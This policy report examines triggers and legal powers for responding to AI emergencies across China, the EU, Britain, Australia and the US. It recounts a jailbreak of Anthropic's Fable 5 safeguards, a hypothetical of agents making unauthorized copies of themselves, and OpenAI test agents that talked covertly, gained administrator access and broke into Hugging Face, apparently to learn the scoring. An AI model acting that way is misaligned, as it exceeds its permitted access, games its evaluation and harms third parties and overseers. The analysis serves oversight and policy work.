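What the criteria could miss depends partly on who holds the information. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model but never learn whether the thief used it to hurt anyone. If the law requires a death or injury before the developer must report, as California's does for stolen models, the report may come too late or not at all. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before writing the rule. Even pooling all the developers' data would not have been enough to detect the Russian influence campaign,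 because their own systems gave no sign of it. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered it.

The test was a good way to find gaps, but it provides little evidence about false alarms. The researchers chose the incidents to cover different risks and awkward cases, and one of the two Russian operations was part of the other. They did not run the flowchart on an ordinary month of minor failures to see how often it would call for an unnecessary international response.

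### Three kinds of trigger

These proposals use three kinds of trigger: harm that has happened, an observed capability or behavior, and a judgment that serious danger is imminent. The $1.4 billion line and the severity scale measure harm. Ortega's weakened claims, the seven indicators and the theft of a model's weights are things that can be observed. RAND's "potentially catastrophic" and Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly" require someone to judge what will happen next. Legislators choose among the same triggers when they define terms such as "covered incident", which in the US AI Kill Switch Act allows the government to order action against a model.

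In a hypothetical case, a company's AI agents pay bills for thousands of businesses and carry out a million tasks a day. The company has told the government that its agents never start extra copies of themselves without permission. Its monitoring software then shows that one agent has started unauthorized copies of itself on a customer's computers.

The behavior trigger fires at once. Under a rule like Ortega's, the company has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to notify the government. But if the monitoring software also wrongly flags one harmless task in every 100,000, it produces 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one truly dangerous event happens each year, only one alarm in 3,651 is real. Inspectors could look into ten reports a day, but the government could not stop the service that often.

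By Wednesday the company has found and stopped 40 unauthorized copies at 12 customers, but it can't confirm that it has found them all. Its experts think there is a 10 percent chance that any remaining copies will disrupt payments across the country, at a cost of $20 billion. Shutting down every agent for a week would prevent this but cost customers $500 million. The expected loss from waiting is $2 billion, four times the cost of the shutdown, so an official who compares these figures orders the shutdown. The judgment trigger has fired two days after the first sign of trouble.

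If the experts' 10 percent estimate is right, nine out of ten such shutdowns would be unnecessary. They would still be worth it, since ten shutdowns cost $5 billion and prevent one $20 billion loss on average. Shutdowns break even when the chance of a loss of control is 2.5 percent. If the true chance is only 1 percent, the government would spend $50 billion on a hundred shutdowns to prevent the same loss. Nobody can currently measure that chance well enough to tell 1 percent from 10, so the decision would depend heavily on whom the official asked.

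If nobody acts and the payments do fail, losses reach $1.4 billion on the Wednesday of the following week, and the harm trigger is met nine days after the first sign. By then there is little doubt that something is wrong, so any remaining false alarms are mostly mistakes about the cause. For example, if an unrelated failure at a bank caused $600 million of the losses, AI caused only $800 million, which is below the threshold.

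A judgment trigger can also miss a real emergency. Before the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the first assessment of an incident, which is to act on the worst outcome consistent with the evidence and revise the decision later. This would catch more real emergencies but also cause more false alarms. In the payments example, it would mean acting from Monday morning as if the $20 billion loss would happen.

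Practice may help officials make these judgments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI emergency. Such sessions can at least show officials what they would need to ask the company.

The three triggers can lead to different actions. An observed behavior is a good reason to require a report and send inspectors, since a false alarm then wastes a few hours of work. An order to stop a widely used system requires someone to judge what will happen if the system keeps running and to give reasons for that judgment. Waiting for confirmed harm makes sense mainly for disaster aid and compensation, where paying for the wrong event is a bigger risk than acting a few days late.

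## National and regional plans: China, the European Union, Britain and Australia

By the end of 2026, China and the European Union each had a text that covered an AI emergency. China had added AI to the monitoring duties in its general disaster plan, while the EU had given a product regulator the power to have a model taken off the market. Britain's government had rejected a shutdown power, and Australia's was still working out where AI fit in its existing crisis arrangements.

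### China

China's all-hazards plan is the National Emergency Response Plan. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in February 2025 to replace a plan from 2005. It mentions AI once, in a passage that asks local governments and ministries to watch for early signs of trouble in fields including weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, unusual financial movements, network data security and AI security.

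Some English-language accounts overstate the place of AI in China's emergency plan. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) says AI security is listed alongside earthquakes "as a potential national disaster". But the plan defines emergencies in a separate passage, which covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. The accidents include nuclear accidents and cybersecurity incidents, and AI does not appear under any of the four headings. The lists are open-ended, so officials could probably include an AI accident under one of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the passage that mentions AI as a monitoring list, but that list is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic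 AI risks. President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for systems of early warning and emergency response for AI is better evidence.

AI's place in the plan matters because the plan assigns leadership by type of emergency. The National Health Commission leads on health, the Ministry of Emergency Management on natural disasters and industrial accidents, and the party's cyberspace office on cybersecurity and data security, but the plan names no leader for AI. The cyberspace office would presumably take charge if an AI system attacked computer networks, and the health commission if someone had used a model to make a pathogen. In the first hours of an incident, though, officials may not know which type of emergency they face.

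The plan and the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, sort most emergencies into four levels of severity, from "general" to "especially major". The level determines who commands: in principle, a county handles a general incident, a city the next level up, and a province the top two, with national leaders stepping in when necessary. This suits an earthquake, which happens in a particular place. An incident involving an AI service with users in every province would have to be escalated quickly, which the plan allows. Under the plan, officials should also raise the response level decisively in an improbable but extreme event.

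The plan gives officials more power to stop private activity than the American emergency statutes do. Once officials have warned that a disaster is likely, they may suspend business, production and transport before it happens, where the law allows it. Whoever started the response also decides when it ends. The State Council investigates the worst emergencies afterwards, but the plan gives courts no role while the measures are in force.

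In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued more specific guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, set four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of the Emergency Response Law. The table shows the guidelines alongside some of the measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest for each phase.

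| Phase | What the guidelines ask of companies | What Zhang and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparations before an emergency | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards planned for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automated checks of what goes into and comes out of a model | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and a watch in data centers for AI copying itself |
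| Response and rescue | Act quickly on an identified emergency | Suspend access to a dangerous model, including inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and exercises based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues find a gap in China's rules for the period before an emergency begins. A company generally has to register its model and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The current standard for the assessment covers 31 risks, mostly concerning content, discrimination, fair dealing and reliability. It does not require tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could copy itself. A draft from February 2024 had included an instruction for companies to pay attention to those dangers.

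Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make registration depend on a "frontier safety policy", in which a developer names dangerous capabilities that its models do not yet have, explains how it will test for them, and commits to specific safeguards for when a model reaches each one. They compare this to a fire-resistant building code rather than a fire escape. The company would make the difficult decisions before an emergency, and the regulator would know about them in advance.

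Voluntary policies of this kind have a poor record, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks, but by December 2025 eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories. Anthropic, which wrote the first frontier safety policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development from the February 2026 version. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make the policies compulsory, which seems right, but companies could still set their thresholds too high. The policies also cover only dangers that somebody thought to test for. They do little for the response phase, since a regulator would still need to decide what to do about a company that crossed its own threshold and carried on.

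Much less is known about what Chinese officials do in practice. The best example so far is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But they were restricting users the state already controlled, much as the US government stopped risky virus research by controlling the grants. Zhang and colleagues present these measures as parallel to the emergency system, not as a use of it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how quickly China could stop a private developer.

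### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product on the European market. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The act defines these systems by where people use them, such as in medical devices or hiring. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission.

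The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer that follows the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it meets its obligations. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should remove one reason for a company's lawyers to delay.

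The act's definition of a serious incident is weak because it requires harm to have already occurred. The incident must have led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. An agent that made unauthorized copies of itself but had not yet damaged anything would not clearly meet this definition.

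Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is closer to an order than the word suggests, because a developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A typical case would probably begin with an incident report or a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91 and, if those are not enough, have the AI Office or outside experts evaluate the model under Article 92. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

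Most of these steps are optional. The Commission can ask for mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Article 93 does not attach this condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that this lets it go straight to a recall in an urgent case. A developer would surely argue the opposite before the EU's courts, which can review the Commission's decisions and cancel or change its fines. Article 93 sets no deadlines and has no separate emergency procedure, so the speed of a recall would depend on how much legal risk the Commission was willing to take.

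The recall power has applied since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems and did not change this date. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the recall power has applied for only four months, so there is hardly any evidence of how the Commission would use it.

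### Britain

On paper, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do. They can use this power only if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, and existing law is too slow or too weak to deal with it. The definition of an emergency includes serious disruption to the supply of money, to communications or to health services, whatever the cause. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week of receiving them. Courts can also strike them down.

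No government has ever used these powers, according to Mason's *When war comes home*, and Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* notes that they are widely regarded as inadequate for a war. The government has asked for views ahead of a review of the act, according to its progress report on national resilience (UK Government, 2026).

British risk planning has mostly treated AI as a slow problem. The 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of threats, discussed AI chiefly as a chronic risk, one that gradually makes other things worse. Each of the register's acute risks, such as a pandemic or an electricity grid failure, has a scenario that planners can prepare for.

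The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, argued in September 2025 that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, an article by Gevao for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarizes the think tank's proposals, which follow Britain's approach to biological threats. The government would obtain information about the dangers frontier models pose, require companies to manage known dangers, and regularly test the country's readiness together with the companies. In an acute incident, ministers could demand information from an AI company, direct its actions and restrict access to its models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies might copy the idea.

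The 2004 act looks broad enough to let ministers close a British data center in an emergency, so the think tank's claim about missing powers needs some qualification. The claim is stronger for the period before an emergency, because ministers can use the act only if one has begun or is about to begin. With AI, they may need the company's own records to know whether that is true. A power to demand those records therefore has to come before the emergency powers, and it is the least drastic power on the think tank's list.

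In September 2026, Andy Burnham's government rejected the most drastic proposal, a "last-resort power" to shut down dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office argued that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). It reasoned that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

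This argument is good when applied to an attack from abroad, because cutting off British customers would not stop a hacker in another country. It is much weaker when applied to harm from a model that British hospitals, banks or councils are using, because cutting off their access would stop the harm to them. A power that works in only some emergencies can still be worth having, so the government would need a different objection, such as the damage a mistaken shutdown would do.

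A month later the government moved closer to its critics' position, though its plans included no power to stop a model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the regime under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and for protecting essential services if AI systems escape human oversight. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which officials expected could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments usually plan for.

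Members of Parliament pressed for one in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee noted that this arrangement guarantees nothing if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also conceded the government's main point, that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law.

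The question became more urgent at the end of the month, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks, a sensible precaution that households can take without waiting for legislation. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reported that the prime minister wanted major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

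### Australia

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, left AI incidents to the country's existing crisis management framework, which assigns a minister, a coordinating department and a plan to each type of hazard. Writing in The Strategist, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, say they think this will go wrong because AI does not match any of those types. Officials would probably treat an AI incident as the closest type, a cyber incident.

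The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, every computer may be working normally, with no break-in. If a model copies itself to avoid its operator, its behavior is the danger, even if nobody has compromised the system. In either case, the cybersecurity minister would be in charge, using a response plan written for hacking, and the people who understand the model might not be involved.

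Grundy and Sadler propose to make AI a named hazard with its own crisis plan. The plan would bring developers, data center operators and safety researchers into the National Coordination Mechanism, the body that brings governments and industry together in a crisis, so that they are in contact with governments before an emergency. It would list possible responses, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems, and record who can authorize each. Since most of the companies are foreign, it would need contacts abroad, especially in the United States.

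Grundy and Sadler also find a gap in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which lets the government, as a last resort, direct the owner of an essential asset to act in a serious incident. The act does not treat advanced AI computing and the running of models as a distinct source of risk. They want the government to review it so that its rules on risk management, information sharing and emergency help clearly cover the operators of high-end AI data centers and essential AI services. This could matter more than the crisis plan because it is the part of the proposal that might let officials compel someone to act. The powers would still cover only what is in Australia, so a model running in Virginia for Australian customers would be much harder to reach than a data center in Sydney.

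Their case for following China is weaker than their case about Australia. They call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but that plan doesn't name a lead body for AI either. Their proposal would be more specific than anything in it.

### Adding AI to a disaster plan, or giving a regulator the power to recall

The two approaches would work differently in the previous section's example, in which a payments company's AI agents started making unauthorized copies of themselves. Nine days after the first warning, payments failed and losses reached the harm threshold.

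In a country where AI was covered only by an all-hazards plan, a duty officer would know on Monday whom to call. By the afternoon, the lead agency could bring together the banks, the company and the security services. Banks could start holding suspicious payments, and businesses could prepare to pay urgent bills by hand. Nobody would need to prove that AI was responsible, because the same steps would help if the cause were a fault at a bank. But on Wednesday, when officials decided that the agents should be switched off for a week, they could only ask the company to do it. If the company refused, they would have to find another law that let them order the shutdown.

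If officials had only a recall power like the EU's, they could require the company to withdraw the agents from 27 countries at once, without declaring an emergency or waiting for the payments to fail. A recall is faster at the stage where the disaster plan provides no further powers, but officials would probably take longer to reach that stage. Demands for documents, an evaluation and a dialogue could easily take more than nine days, and if the Commission skipped these steps, it would have to defend its decision in court with little evidence. The AI Act also gives the AI Office no role in helping thousands of businesses that have suddenly lost the system that pays their bills.

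Neither approach does much about a model whose weights are already on people's computers, since a recall cannot bring the copies back. A developer could also comply with a European recall and keep the model running everywhere else, which is a version of the British government's objection. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California is not on the European market. A disaster plan would cover that model only once someone outside the company knew there was a problem.

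Britain and Australia would do better to start with the plan, because it costs little, helps whatever the cause, and does not depend on authority over foreign companies. They should add the power to demand information soon after, since a plan is of little use if officials learn about an incident from the news. The case for adding a shutdown power depends on how much essential work runs on these models, and that amount is growing. The EU, by contrast, already has the legal power, but before using it on a widely used model, the Commission would need to know which hospitals, banks and public services depend on the model and how long they could manage without it.

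## June 2026: the US government has two Anthropic models withdrawn

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a letter about exports to force Anthropic to withdraw two AI models. Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. The EU's power to recall AI models took effect seven weeks later.

Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist.

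### The order of June 2

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

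Under one clause, nothing in the framework section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, so Commerce could still use export law against a model. Commerce's letter ten days later therefore probably did not violate the order.

### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

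On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico reconstruction based on anonymous officials. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Officials said the NSA had looked at the findings. By Friday morning, the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff were discussing what to do.

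They asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that afternoon and argued that the bypass was narrow. The two sides still disagree about what happened. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark IAPP also reported, that the administration had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

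They also disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later tested other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the test. Officials have not published anything as specific.

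### How an export rule stopped a product at home

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or releasing it to any "foreign person", which roughly means anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement also covered foreign persons inside the United States, because American rules treat releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country, so some of Anthropic's employees lost access.

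Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both off for everyone.

Commerce can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly often to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that applies when Commerce finds an "unacceptable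 risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

This finding is a judgment about what might happen. Officials did not have to show that anyone had been harmed or that a foreign spy had used the model, and the president did not have to declare an emergency.

It is doubtful that the law covers a chatbot. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that lawmakers thought the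 department lacked this power. The letter's scope is also strange, since a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence hardly explains a ban on every foreigner.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the authority at least plausible. One theory is that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Based on the letter's published text, Commerce has a good case for authority over access by employees who handle the weights and a weak one for authority over access by ordinary users.

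### Notice, appeal and the way out

Anthropic had a few hours' notice. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic could apply for a license through Commerce's online portal. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), the license requirement lasted until the department's export control bureau revised or withdrew it. The department that imposed the restriction would therefore also decide when it ended.

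Nobody outside Commerce had to approve the letter either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on June 18 what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction and who would decide. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice procedures in the 2018 act.

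Going to court was difficult because the act exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic did not sue over the letter while it negotiated. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned. As with the low-power tests at Shoreham, the dispute ended before a judge could rule on whether the government had acted lawfully.

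The measure ended through negotiation. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. In the same letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

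By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company had promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick reports of significant jailbreaks and computing power for testing. The public record does not show which of these satisfied officials. The promises may have mattered as much as the safeguard. Anthropic expects people to find other techniques, so blocking one was a modest remedy if the danger was as serious as Sacks said.

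Bloomberg published the June 12 letter, but Amazon's report, the NSA's view of it and Commerce's own assessment are still not public. It is also unclear how much an earlier worry about China contributed to the decision. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the letter, after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the controls to that access. Chinese access would fit the letter's legal grounds much better than a jailbreak does.

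### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial reversal, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

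OpenAI received no public order to hold the model back, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignores the process in the June order, and that companies now know this. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. Kessler's remark strongly supports this conclusion. Lutnick also described the government's work on Fable 5 as an effort to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

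The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

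### A fast power with no published trigger

Commerce issued a warning on Thursday and a binding order under existing law on Friday evening. No other government described so far has stopped a frontier model that quickly. The episode also did limited damage. Anthropic's older models kept running, and few hospitals or banks could have come to depend on Fable 5, which was three days old. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

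It objects that no published rule limits how a president uses this power. Officials could let one political party's committee test a new model before an election while refusing the other, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor. Anthropic argues that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release anything, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. R Street, a free-market think tank, likewise asks whether the government can now shut down software whenever somebody reports a flaw.

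The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before a court hearing, but it doesn't justify keeping the standard secret. Nuclear plants have written action levels and can still declare an emergency within minutes. Commerce could have published a threshold for dangerous hacking abilities and still sent its letter on Friday evening, with an independent review the following week. Anthropic has said it supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process, and members of Congress have since proposed several bills.

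Export law is also a poor general shutdown power. It cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified its users' nationality could obey the same letter and keep serving an American criminal. If a model escaped its developers' control inside a laboratory in California, a rule about foreign intelligence services would be a strange basis for ordering the developers to shut it down.

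### Who does what, and who would be in charge

The June order and a companion national security memorandum, NSPM-11, divided responsibility for AI security among many agencies. The table draws mainly on Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, which describes these roles as of June 2026.

| Body | Main AI security task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered" | June order |
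| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws and helps run the voluntary framework | June order |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Directs civilian agencies' cyber defenses and helps states and infrastructure operators get security tools | June order |
| Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Commerce's export control bureau | Restricts foreign access to technology | Export control law |
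| Energy Department | Commissions secure computing facilities and an AI test range | NSPM-11 |
| Director of national intelligence | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI | NSPM-11 |
| FBI | Investigates computer intrusions | Existing law |

Neither document assigned a task to the bureau that stopped Fable 5. CISA, which would do much of the practical work of responding to a large cyberattack, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The order does not mention FEMA.

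On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

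On December 3 the White House announced deadlines under the accord. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors may find problems earlier than the government would, but they can't order a company to stop or tell a hospital what to do when the model it uses goes offline.

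As far as the public record shows, none of these arrangements puts a particular official in charge of responding to an AI emergency. Clayton now seems the most likely person for a worried official to call, but the director of national intelligence has no general power to give orders to private companies. In June, whichever senior officials joined the calls made the decision, and Lutnick signed the letter because export law happened to provide a way to act. Commerce could send another letter at any time, even about a model that thousands of businesses rely on, and the June order makes no one responsible for warning them first.

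## The Hugging Face break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI learned of its role a week after the attack ended. On July 23, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. The bill may not have applied to the attack.

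### Who noticed and who stopped it

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first signs came in late May. An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. The responders found the agents passing messages through an internal server, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

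A week later the agents' activity knocked out that server. This time OpenAI opened a security incident, discovered that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand the message board's significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later investigated and counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another over the following days, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

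The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, mostly over a weekend. The company detected them with AI-assisted monitoring, shut them out and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Its investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked their requests. The investigators then switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

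On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs, and during that time agents took administrator control of a research cluster.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies when OpenAI realized it was responsible. On July 20, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI (2026) credits its security team with discovering the activity internally, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and was about something else.

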